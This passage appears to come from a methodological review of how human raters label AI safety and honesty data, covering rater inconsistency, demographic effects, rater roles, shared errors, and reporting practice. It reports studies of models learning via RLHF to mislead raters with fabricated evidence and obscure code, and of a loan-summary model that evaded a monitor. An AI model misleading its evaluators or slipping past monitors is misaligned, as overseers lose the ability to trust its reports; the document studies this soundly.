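Decades of survey research suggest two reasons a rater might score the same exchange inconsistently. People often answer questions they have no opinion on, to be cooperative, and survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes. People also construct opinions on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a PRISM rater gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 57% to non-attitudes and 32% to opinions constructed on the spot. These percentages are rough because the researchers sorted the cases by judging whether the content gave anyone a reason to have a preference.

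The PluriHarms result on harm matters more for safety claims. The less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half did. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Because the errors leaned towards "harmless" instead of cancelling out, a laboratory that kept such raters could publish a lower rate of harm.

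The new verdicts aren't necessarily correct. Part of the pattern may be arithmetic, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing inconsistent raters may therefore also favor strict ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the models that developers train on the labels. But a paper should report a filtering decision that can change almost a fifth of the verdicts, ideally with the results before and after. Laboratories also can't avoid the problem by choosing whom they recruit, since demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency.

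Repeating items doesn't show whether a disagreement comes from an ambiguous rubric. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each will repeat their original answers a month later, and their disagreement will look like a stable difference in values.

### Asking for reasons

Written explanations can expose that kind of misunderstanding. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a Strange Pic*, asked 637 people to judge how harmful AI-generated images were, each shown with the prompt that produced it, and collected 5,372 optional comments. The instructions told raters to focus on the image, but many judged the prompt too. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is." Others found distorted faces disturbing, or took them as a sign of pain, although the instructions did not mention image quality. If a rater labels an image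 harmful for either reason, the label doesn't measure what the researchers intended.

The study also shows how a vague question can change the apparent difference between groups. Raters scored each image from 0 to 4 twice, once for harm to themselves and once for harm to others. Black raters' average exceeded White raters' by 0.39 for harm to themselves but by only 0.19 for harm to others. If a rubric's only question is "Is this harmful?", each rater can choose which kind of harm to score.

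The reasons raters give are also imperfect evidence of why they disagree. A third of the raters left no comments and 14% left more than 20, so the comments overrepresent talkative people. Oesterling and colleagues also cite psychological research showing that people often cannot accurately report how they reached a decision, and may justify it afterwards. Comments are therefore better evidence of misunderstanding than of principled disagreement. A complaint about the prompt shows what the rater was judging, but a rater who cites fairness may have thought of it only when asked.

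### Comparing groups: DICES-350

If disagreement reflects people's experience and values, groups with different experiences may label the same items differently. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), by a team based mostly at Google, describes a dataset built to study this. Its more controlled part, DICES-350, contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The team recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in 12 groups that combined three age bands with four ethnic categories (Asian, Black, Latine and White). Every rater judged all 350 conversations, so no group received harder material than another. Raters answered 16 safety questions about the chatbot's last reply, and any "yes" made the overall rating "unsafe".

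The researchers then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. On average, the remaining 104 rated just over 60% of the conversations safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. The published counts show that the researchers removed 14 of the 61 men but 5 of the 62 women, and 6 of the 29 Black raters but none of the 22 Latine raters. Each removal may have been justified, but together they altered a panel designed to be balanced. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that raters in the wider DICES data also came under suspicion if they disagreed with other raters unusually often. The researchers checked these suspects by hand before excluding anyone, but this criterion could still remove exactly the dissenters whom the project was meant to include.

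One conversation shows why the researchers expected groups to differ. A user proposes looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the reply unsafe, including 70% of the 23 Black raters but 36% of the 25 White raters. With groups this small, chance would produce such a gap a few times in a hundred, and the researchers had 350 conversations to choose from. However, the history of lynching is an independent reason to expect Black and White Americans to differ here, so the gap is more credible than it would be for a conversation about cooking.

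The broader results are less clear. When Aroyo and colleagues compared agreement within ethnic groups, Latine raters agreed most by a measure of inter-rater reliability, but White raters agreed most by two measures of how strongly answers concentrated on one option. Homan and colleagues analysed 252 raters and 1,340 conversations from the whole DICES collection, with a model that gave each rater and each conversation its own baseline. Neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect alone, but some combinations did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to report a problem, and East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe. Age also had an effect, but its direction is uncertain because the paper's text describes "safe" ratings falling with age, while the caption of the age plot describes "unsafe" ratings falling with age.

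These estimates warrant caution. Many of the raters lived in India, and the published model formulas include no term for country, so the South Asian result may partly reflect where the raters lived. The East Asian result is based on 24 raters across both genders.

### When demographics explain little

Several later studies found that raters' demographics do little to predict how they will label. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalysed four datasets of offensive, toxic or hateful comments. In two of them, no rater characteristic had a clear effect by itself once the model gave each rater a separate baseline. One of the two was POPQUORN, whose creators had reported differences associated with age, gender, race and education.

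Maurer and colleagues suggest that the separate baselines may account for the change. In the data they used, POPQUORN's 262 raters each labelled about 50 comments. If one 60-year-old is unusually strict, a model without separate baselines treats that person's labels as 50 pieces of evidence about older people, while a model with them treats the labels as evidence about one strict person. The method also shrinks small effects towards zero, so these results don't rule out modest group differences.

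In a third dataset, D3CODE, Maurer and colleagues randomly split the raters into two halves with similar demographics and analysed each separately. Only about half of the effects appeared in both. A researcher who had recruited only one half would have published several group differences that the other half did not confirm. The only rater characteristic with an effect of its own in both halves was how much importance a person placed on protecting vulnerable people, which is a moral attitude rather than a demographic category.

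Studies that try to predict labels have found similar results. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) trained language models to predict individual raters' judgments, and Xu and Jurgens conclude from it that the models relied more on patterns specific to each person than on those shared by a group. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) describes an analysis of eight datasets in which attributes such as age, gender, income and political leaning explained only a limited part of the variation between raters. In *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) compared DICES-350 with four other datasets. They found that demographics predicted ratings of offensiveness, politeness, toxicity and doctors' communication with patients better than the safety ratings in DICES-350,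 where the signal was weak even though researchers had designed DICES to study group differences.

These findings are compatible with the lynching example, because groups can differ sharply on a few items but hardly at all on average. Differences in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. Maurer and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues in which more conservative raters scored anti-Black statements as less toxic than other raters did, but scored African American English as more toxic. An average over both kinds of text would understate how much political outlook matters. In POPQUORN, age had no clear effect by itself, but hateful words raised older raters' scores more than younger raters'.

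How much raters' demographics matter therefore depends on what they are rating. Maurer and colleagues recommend having many women of different backgrounds label slurs aimed at women. When raters judge transcripts in which an assistant lies about running a program's tests, their ages probably matter much less than whether they can read the log.

### Inferring each rater's rules

Oesterling and colleagues developed a way to study raters' reasoning without asking them to explain it. They first use language models to list concepts that might appear in a conversation, such as "model: changing the subject", and to mark which concepts each conversation contains. An algorithm then searches for a short set of rules that reproduces one rater's labels. A rule might classify a conversation as unsafe if it contains both a false claim and a change of subject, and conversations that match no rule count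 as safe. They then compare these rules with rules fitted to safety experts' labels, and examine conversations that the two sets classify differently.

In DICES-350, some raters marked conversations unsafe when the user was offensive, even if the chatbot replied safely. These raters had misunderstood the task, which was to judge the reply, much as the image raters did when they judged the prompt. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labelled such replies safe, but the policy was unclear about both cases. The method also detected differences between groups of raters. When a user argued that the Earth is flat, the chatbot responded with kind remarks about nature and a question about Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to consider this unsafe, while older raters were more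 likely to accept it.

The same possibilities complicate the lynching example. Some raters may have objected to the user's words, some to the lack of a refusal, and others to a reply that seemed to condone racial violence. The gap between 70% and 36% could reflect all three objections.

The inferred rules are useful leads, but they need checking with the raters. In the published accuracy tests, the rules reproduced roughly 70% to 90% of labels, but those labels came from language models or were datasets' final reference labels, not individual people's judgments. The DICES analysis also used all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had rejected, so some of the apparent misunderstandings may come from those 19. Researchers still have to decide whether a rule reflects a misunderstanding or what the rater believes.

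### What a rater stands for

Once a laboratory has dealt with careless raters and unclear instructions, it still has to decide what to do when raters disagree, and the answer depends on why it asked them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases that the designers have no time to read. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to help decide how the system behaves. The paper discusses training labels, but the distinction is just as useful for labels that support a safety claim.

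Suppose a user asks how to find an ex-partner's new address so they can return some belongings, and the assistant explains how to search public records. Three of five raters label the response harmful.

If raters stand in for the designers, the correct label is the one the designers would have chosen. Disagreement between raters then suggests that the rubric has not conveyed the designers' view of such cases. A designer can settle it by reading the response, and could overrule even a unanimous panel. OpenAI's researchers took this approach in 2022 with InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. As Coyne recounts, they stated that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they selected raters partly for agreement with their own labels.

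If raters are judging a fact, such as whether a response would help a stalker, the strength of their vote as evidence depends on how accurate they are. Suppose the response is equally likely to be harmful or harmless before anyone votes, and each rater is independently right 70% of the time. If five raters vote 3 to 2 that it is harmful, the chance that it is harmful is 70%, the same as if only one rater had voted, because two votes on each side cancel out. A 5-to-0 vote would raise the chance to about 99%. If only 4% of similar responses are harmful, the 3-to-2 vote raises the chance to just 9%. Differences in expertise can reverse the verdict. With even odds beforehand, if the two dissenters are specialists who are right 90% of the time and the other three raters are right 60% of the time, there is a 96% chance that the dissenters are correct.

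If the raters provide evidence about a community's views, the 60% (three of five raters) is the useful result because it estimates how many people in that community would consider the response harmful. Replacing it with the label "harmful" discards the number the researchers wanted. But five raters give a very imprecise estimate. Even if they are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 95%.

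If the raters have authority, their vote can settle the question even if no independently correct answer exists. Coyne treats majority rule as a natural starting point, and notes that people have more reason to accept losing one vote if they have a chance of winning others. A group that loses every vote has much less reason to accept the result. Raters have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample and the developer has agreed to be bound by their votes, which Coyne observes developers seldom do explicitly.

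A paper should therefore disclose different things depending on the role its raters play:

| Role of the raters | What the paper should disclose | Does high agreement support the labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | Whose policy the raters applied, how they learned it, how often they matched the designers' labels, and how often designers overruled them | Yes |
| Evidence about a fact | Relevant expertise, accuracy on items with known answers, and whether raters worked independently | Yes, if their errors are independent |
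| Evidence about a community's views | Which community, how the researchers sampled it, and the share of raters who chose each label | Not necessarily, because the community may be divided |
| Authority | How the researchers chose the panel, the voting rule, the votes by group, and any decisions the developer overrode | Not necessarily, because a divided vote can still be legitimate |

The choice can change the reported unsafe rate. In DICES-350, in-house safety experts disagreed with the raters' majority on 34% of conversations. The experts called 30% of the conversations unsafe when the majority called them safe, and the reverse happened for 4%. A laboratory that used the experts' labels would report an unsafe rate 26 percentage points higher than one that used the majority's. The raters missed many unsafe conversations if their job was to apply company policy, but if it was to represent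 public opinion, the difference means that the experts were stricter than the panel.

Coyne also warns against claiming one role for raters while designing the project for another. A company might present its labels as the judgment of a diverse public after dismissing raters who disagreed with its staff. The public would then seem responsible for labels that the company mostly controlled. Vague instructions can also leave raters with different ideas of their job. If they are told only to judge whether a response is harmful, some may apply what they take to be company policy while others give their own opinions, and this will account for some of their disagreement.

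### Whether to keep disagreement in the data

Researchers have traditionally combined raters' labels for each item into one and discarded the individual labels. In 2015 Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty challenged this practice in *Truth Is a Lie*, where they questioned whether each item has a single true label. In 2022 Barbara Plank proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between raters, to distinguish them from errors. Federico Cabitza, Andrea Campagner and Valerio Basile set out the broader position, known as perspectivism, in a 2023 paper. Perspectivists want researchers to preserve individual judgments and build models that represent a range of views.

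They argue partly that a majority label depends on who is on the panel. If everyone had rated the reply to the lynching question in the same proportions as the White raters, the majority would not have called it unsafe. With the Black raters' proportions, the majority would easily have done so. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in DICES-350 had distinctive rules that picked out conversations they considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. A dataset that contains only majority labels omits those objections and doesn't show whether a vote was narrow or unanimous. Item-level labels preserve this information, which can't be recovered from the majority, and still let readers calculate the majority themselves.

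One objection to keeping every rater's label is that a safety policy needs a single decision. The assistant must either explain how to search public records or decline, and knowing that 60% of raters object doesn't settle which. Perspectivists can reply that storing labels and making decisions are separate steps. A developer with all five labels could follow the majority on mild rudeness but block a response that might help a stalker if two raters object. With the same labels, readers could recalculate the published rate under a different rule.

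Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the distinctive rules of underrepresented groups to those of the majority, so that the policy also covers material that only those groups consider harmful. This would protect people whom a majority vote ignores. But the added rules can only make the policy stricter, because they can only classify conversations as unsafe, so a group that finds the majority too cautious would gain nothing. Developers who preserve disagreement still have to choose whose objections should prevail, but other people can examine that choice.

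Critics also object that demographic labels are crude. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified their categories to make recruitment and analysis manageable. Xu and Jurgens warn against the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring an individual's view from a group average. About 30% of the Black raters did not call the lynching reply unsafe, and a model that assigned one "Black perspective" to all the Black raters would misrepresent that 30%. Treating each group as a unit can also exaggerate the boundaries between groups.

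This is a good reason not to predict people's judgments from their demographics, but demographics can still guide recruitment. A panel that includes people from the groups a response might harm is more likely to notice the harm, even if those people don't speak for everyone in their group. Researchers can also group raters by how they label, if the dataset keeps each person's answers together. Individual labels should take priority over group averages because demographics explained so little in the later studies. Demographic details also raise privacy concerns that anonymous individual labels largely avoid.

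A more serious worry is that researchers looking for minority views may mistake random clicks for them, because a dataset that keeps every label also keeps the careless ones. Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement in DICES from rater error, poor task design and low-quality items. Xu and Jurgens make a similar point about the wider literature, where confusion and fatigue may look like differences in perspective. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) calls for methods that distinguish errors from real differences in view. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should establish whether answers reflect preferences at all before debating how to combine them.

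They are right about the order, but majority voting doesn't solve the problem either. It gives a careless click the same weight as a considered judgment, and if a dataset includes only the result, readers can't tell which ratings were careless. Ghafouri and colleagues could identify inconsistent raters only because PRISM and PluriHarms included each person's scores.

Testing for noise need not take much extra work. The invented laboratory's two raters disagreed about 40 of the 1,000 transcripts and both flagged another 20. The laboratory could show each rater those 60 again a few weeks later, mixed with 60 that neither had flagged, which would add 12% to the labelling work. If the raters mostly repeated their original answers on the 40 disputed transcripts, carelessness probably wouldn't explain the disagreement, and the laboratory could ask for their reasons and re-examine the rubric. If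 they changed their answers about half the time, the laboratory would have no grounds for calling the disagreement a difference in values.

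## When raters agree and are wrong

Two raters can agree on every transcript, repeat their labels a month later, and still be wrong. Suppose 80 of the invented laboratory's 1,000 transcripts are deceptive, and each rater recognises only half of them. If each misses a random half, both raters flag the same 20, each flags another 20 alone, and neither flags the last 20. These numbers gave the kappa of 0.48. Now suppose both raters miss the same 40 because the assistant sounds confident in those transcripts. They agree on all 1,000, so kappa is 1, even though each rater still misses 40 deceptive transcripts.

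Adding raters would solve the problem of random misses, but it wouldn't help when all the raters make the same mistake. If 80 of 1,000 transcripts were deceptive and five raters each missed a random half of the 80, only two or three would be missed by all five. But if 40 of the 80 had a confident tone and every rater trusted that tone, even a hundred raters would miss those 40, and the laboratory would report a deception rate of 4% when the true rate was 8%.

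Some shared errors come from ordinary psychology. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, review research showing that people tend to judge easily read text as truer, and that a good overall impression affects their judgment of particular qualities (the halo effect). A bad rubric also leads raters who follow it to make the same mistake. Raters can also make the same mistake when they can't check a claim. If an assistant says a backup has finished and neither rater can open the log, both will probably believe it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could also push many raters' preferences in the same direction. They propose ways to test this but have no results yet.

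### Random and systematic error

Systematic mistakes can do more damage than random ones even when the agreement coefficient is the same. Reidsma and Carletta showed this with a simulation in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008). They generated 3,000 items with known true labels, then corrupted the labels to imitate human mistakes. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items and tested it on the other 1,000 against both the corrupted labels and the true ones, which researchers with real data don't have.

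When the simulated raters made random mistakes, the network scored better against the true labels than against the corrupted ones, because the mistakes contained no pattern for it to learn. When the raters overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and its measured accuracy was higher than its real accuracy whenever kappa fell below a threshold. That threshold was about 0.55 when the input strongly predicted the true label, but when the relationship was weak it could be above 0.8, the level many researchers in the field treated as a guarantee of good data.

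Systematic error can also distort a simple comparison of rates. Suppose the laboratory compares a model that sounds hesitant with one that sounds confident, using 1,000 transcripts from each, and reports the share that the average rater flags:

| | Truly deceptive | Share each rater catches | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random misses, hesitant model | 80 | 50% | 4% |
| Random misses, confident model | 80 | 50% | 4% |
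| Misses that depend on tone, hesitant model | 100 | 60% | 6% |
| Misses that depend on tone, confident model | 100 | 20% | 2% |

Whether the raters miss deception at random or miss more of it when the model sounds confident, the label counts for the 2,000 transcripts are the same, provided their misses are otherwise independent. Both raters flag 40 transcripts, each flags another 40 alone, and neither flags 1,880, so kappa is 0.48. If the misses are random, the laboratory underestimates both models' deception rates but compares the models fairly. If the misses depend on tone, it reports that the hesitant model deceives three times as often as the confident one, when they deceive equally often.

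Calculating kappa separately for each model would give some warning here, because it would be 0.57 for the hesitant model and 0.18 for the confident one. Reidsma and Carletta also suggest testing whether one rater's labels predict the other's, using only the items on which the two disagreed. That test can't work for a yes-or-no label, because on every disputed item one rater said yes and the other said no. Comparing how often each rater used each label is more useful. Neither check can find a mistake that both raters made on the same item, because they agreed on that item.

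### False, misleading and deceptive

Honesty is especially hard to label because the rater must know both what is true and what the model represented as true. Papers sometimes use "false", "misleading" and "deceptive" loosely, but each label needs different evidence:

| Label | What the rater must establish | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | The statement does not match the facts | A log, a reliable source or relevant expertise | The assistant says the backup finished, and the log shows that it failed |
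| Misleading | The response would give a reasonable reader a false belief, even if every sentence is true | The facts, including any that the response left out, and what the reader wanted to know | Asked whether the files are safe, the assistant says only that the backup started on time |
| Deceptive | The model represented the truth differently and responded as it did to create a false belief | All of the above, plus evidence of what the model took to be true and why it responded as it did | The assistant has read the failure message and reports success to avoid a complaint |

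Misleading omissions are easy to overlook because the rater has to notice something that isn't there. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that omissions were harder for people to detect than any other flaw it tested in a chain of reasoning. Language models given the same task caught 30% to 68% of omissions, compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions. A rater who sees only the assistant's reply may be unable to detect an omission at all.

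To label an answer "deceptive", researchers have to study what the model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), for example, pressures a model to lie and then asks it about the same fact three times without pressure. If the unpressured answers are inconsistent, the researchers record that the model has no belief. The method separates honesty from accuracy, since a model that repeats a falsehood it believes is inaccurate but honest.

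Comparing answers can still mislead. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) compares a model's answers to a simple question and a related complex one, but acknowledges that a model might get only the simple one right because the complex one was too hard. The appendix to *Did you lie?* (2026) says more generally that several beliefs can produce the same behaviour, and does not claim that any one method is enough to verify a belief.

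Even when raters know what a model believes, they may not know its purpose. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds more critically, which got past the monitor. A rater cannot tell from this behaviour whether the model planned it or did it out of habit. Smith and colleagues recommend changing the scenario, including what the model believes, and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

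Some researchers therefore make a narrower claim. *Telling FIBS* (2026) targets "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model believes to be false, whatever its purpose in making them. This leaves out true but misleading statements. Asad and colleagues kept the broader label but had their monitor record "not deceptive" whenever the evidence was insufficient, so their rates leave out deception that left no clear trace. If raters see only transcripts without the model's reasoning, a laboratory can usually defend "false" or "misleading" better than "deceptive".

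### Assertive wording

Factual errors are simpler to judge, and experiments on them show how easily tone can mislead raters. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions made some responses assertive and others cautious. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each response, and the researchers checked a subset of 300 examples themselves. After excluding refusals, the two groups reported these shares of responses with a factual error:

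| Style | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the styles in the opposite order to the researchers. A laboratory that relied on the crowdworkers would have concluded that the assertive responses were the most accurate. The researchers' percentages probably rest on 60 or fewer responses per style, so their exact order is uncertain. The researchers also knew the hypothesis, and they describe their own labels as "not strictly an unbiased set of ratings". But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for either problem to explain easily.

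Standard quality checks gave little sign of a problem. In an earlier experiment from the same paper, the crowdworkers correctly marked down more than 97% of decoy responses written for a different request. Their agreement on factual errors, measured by Gwet's AC1, was 0.64, which Hosking and colleagues considered good. These results suggest the raters were paying attention, but spotting an irrelevant response takes much less work than checking a fact.

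The instructions told raters to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but few people could have verified many facts in the time raters typically spent. The researchers paid 60 pence for each pair of responses checked for errors and report a median payment of more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time, the rater had to look for seven kinds of error in both responses.

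### Approval without correctness

If raters reward persuasive answers, a model trained on their judgments may learn to persuade them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models of about seven billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and the other wrote programs. They used tasks with known answers so they could compare what raters approved with what was correct.

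They hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge the reading answers, and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. For each task, the raters evaluated responses to 250 questions from the models before and after RLHF, without knowing which version they were reading. They had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, could run the programs, and earned more for correct judgments. The researchers tried two training signals for the reading task, one based on general chatbot preferences and one based on judgments of similar answers:

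| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training hardly changed how often the model was correct. Each reading question had two possible answers, so raters with a 58.5% error rate did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes with both versions of the model and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained one, so they weren't trying less hard. In every comparison, at least 71% of raters made more errors after the model was trained, so the problem wasn't limited to a few gullible people.

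The trained reading model fabricated more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and some of its incorrect programs passed every test the raters devised. In the programming task, raters' verdicts correlated more closely with each other (0.63) than with the correct answers (0.49). Readers who saw only the correlation between raters would overestimate the quality of the labels.

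The three-minute time limit is the main reason for caution. The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which few people can read carefully in that time. Raters with an hour would probably have done much better. But Wen and colleagues point out that people often spend only about a minute giving feedback on chatbots, so the limit was generous by comparison. They also found that a model trained directly on correctness misled raters far less often, which suggests that the flawed training signal, not RLHF itself, was responsible.

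### Stronger models and longer reasoning

Later work suggests that raters still struggle, although much of the evidence on stronger models comes from automated raters. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 undergraduates who had passed a maths test to judge 40 answers to competition-level maths problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's explanation. The difference is about four judgments out of 152, so it could easily be chance. The explanations didn't clearly hurt accuracy, but they didn't help as a reader might expect.

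Zhu and colleagues then used language models as raters to compare seven AI systems. The explanations from the most accurate systems tended to be among the least useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The team also tested one model before and after training on preference data. Before the training, the model's explanations led the automated raters to reject 72% of the wrong maths answers they would otherwise have accepted. After the training, the raters rejected 60%. *Variation in Verification* (2025), which also used automated raters, suggests that this happens because weaker models often contradict themselves or make other obvious mistakes that help raters spot wrong answers, while stronger models make fewer of them.

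People may be vulnerable in the same way, but these studies don't prove it, because the automated raters agreed only moderately with the students (kappas of about 0.5). Asad and colleagues offer more direct evidence that people find some deceptive answers more persuasive than others. They showed people pairs of deceptive answers without revealing how easy the model had rated each one to defend. In 78% of comparisons, people said they would be more likely to follow the answer the model had rated easier to defend.

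Reading a model's reasoning doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, showed seven graduate students harmful requests together with a model's written reasoning about them. The students, who all worked with language models, had to predict whether the final response would be safe or unsafe. One group first received 100 examples with the outcomes marked, and the other received none:

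| Group | F1 | Accuracy | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| With examples | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.29 |
| Without examples | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

F1 runs from 0 to 1, and here it falls when a rater mistakes a safe response for an unsafe one or the reverse. The trained group did worse on every measure, but with seven people and 60 test items, the differences in F1 and accuracy could be due to chance. The results are better evidence that the examples didn't help than that they did harm. The accuracy figures also look better than they are, because up to 75% of the responses in the researchers' data were unsafe, and a student who always answered "unsafe" might have scored almost as well.

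In interviews, some students said they relied on the length of the reasoning or on words such as "illegal", neither of which consistently predicted the outcome. One spent more than an hour on the examples without finding a reliable strategy. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations for the same 100 examples outperformed both groups. The activations therefore contained the information needed for a good prediction, which the students could not get from the text.

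### Expertise, time and access

These results show that a rater's credentials are weak evidence that they can do the task. The students in the reasoning experiment had relevant backgrounds, as did the programmers Wen and colleagues hired. A paper should describe its raters' expertise and also report how accurately they judged the kind of item they were given. For a claim that an assistant lies about running tests, "raters identified 17 of 20 false test reports" is more informative than "computer science graduates".

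Papers should give both the time limit and the time raters typically took. Raters who have 90 seconds per response are unlikely to check facts online, even if the instructions tell them to. Papers should also list the material and tools raters had, such as logs, source documents, a search engine or the ability to run code, and, if possible, report how often raters used them.

The form of the question affects how much checking raters do. Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting a long answer into individual facts so that raters can check each one without relying on their impression of the whole. They found that nine of the 19 papers they sampled from leading medical journals measured correctness and completeness with rating scales that depend on the rater's impression. Raters who check individual facts should also judge the overall impression separately, because a response can mislead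 through its emphasis even if every fact in it is true.

### Items with known answers

To measure raters' accuracy, a laboratory can mix in items whose correct labels it already knows. Suppose it adds 20 transcripts in which the assistant is known, from logs and other records, to have deceived the user, and the raters catch 10. If they flag 4% of the real transcripts as deceptive, that suggests a true rate of about 8%. This estimate assumes that raters rarely flag honest transcripts and that the added transcripts are as hard to judge as the real ones. The laboratory also needs to include transcripts known to be honest, because raters could catch every lie by flagging everything.

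The known answers used to test raters have to come from something other than rater agreement. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) used four examples on which earlier annotators had agreed strongly to test whether its annotators understood the task. This is a reasonable way to check understanding, but if the earlier annotators shared a mistake, anyone who avoided it would fail the test. Examples with strong agreement also tend to be easy, so raters may do well on them and badly on the cases that matter.

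Deliberately planted lies have a different weakness as test items, because they may be easier to catch than errors that emerge from ordinary RLHF. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that used a model's internal activations. It had identified planted flaws in programs almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on the errors from RLHF. Human raters may show the same gap. A paper should therefore say where its known-answer items came from, how researchers established the answers, and how raters did on deceptive and honest items separately.

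### Blinding

Raters who know they are reading the company's new model may expect it to be safer, and raters who know the hypothesis may look harder for evidence that supports it. Researchers should hide the model's identity and the hypothesis from raters where they can. When raters compare two models, researchers should also shuffle the order of the responses. Elangovan and colleagues warn that a fixed order can reveal which model is which, and that the first response a rater sees may affect how they judge the second.

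Raters can infer from the questions what the researchers care about. Hosking and colleagues found that raters who had just checked a response for specific errors gave overall quality scores that correlated more strongly with those errors than other raters' scores did. A paper should therefore publish its questions in the order raters saw them.

Raters who regularly use a model may recognise its style even when its name is hidden. Researchers can check for this by asking raters at the end which model they think they were judging. If most of them guess correctly, the paper shouldn't describe the evaluation as blind without reporting that result. Researchers who label outputs from their own experiment usually can't be blind to the hypothesis, but a colleague can remove the model names and mix the conditions before the labelling starts.

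### AI help

Raters may also ask a chatbot for the answer. This can raise agreement without improving accuracy, because two raters who consult the same chatbot are no longer independent. If they consult the model they are evaluating, they may repeat its mistakes.

AI use varies greatly between recruitment platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. They suspected 8% of the 50 Prolific participants and 83.7% of the 49 Mechanical Turk participants of using AI, based mainly on tracking copying and pasting, but could not confirm individual cases. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together.

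Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, cite a higher estimate from a 2025 study, in which 34% of Prolific participants said they had used AI for open-ended questions. They also surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had noticed workers using AI, and experienced researchers were more likely to have noticed it. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to complete the survey.

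All these figures concern written answers. Raters who only click "deceptive" or "not deceptive" may use AI less because they have less to write. But their use would be harder to detect, because they could show a transcript to a chatbot and click its answer without pasting anything back. The share of safety labels produced this way is unknown.

Common checks for AI use are unreliable. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use, 28 treated unusually fast work as a sign of it. But in Xu and Malkin's study, suspected users took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, a difference that could be due to chance. When asked directly, none of the Prolific participants admitted using AI, including those whose copying and pasting looked suspicious. A comprehension question worked better, with 67% of suspected users answering correctly compared with 91% of the others.

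Asking raters not to use AI takes almost no effort. Xu and Malkin suspected AI use by none of the 50 Prolific participants they asked not to use it, and by four of the 50 they didn't ask. The difference is encouraging but too small to prove that the request worked. A paper should state whether it allowed AI help, how it looked for undisclosed use, and how many raters or labels it removed as a result. If raters were allowed to use a model, the paper should name it so that readers can tell whether it was also the model being evaluated.

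## How many raters and items a claim needs

Adding raters averages out mistakes that differ from person to person, but it can't correct a mistake that every rater makes. How much it helps depends on how a paper uses the labels. If each transcript gets one label from one rater, readers need to know whether another rater would have given the same label. If the paper averages a panel's labels, readers need to know whether another panel would have produced the same average. An average can be highly reproducible even when the individual labels are not.

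### One rater or a panel

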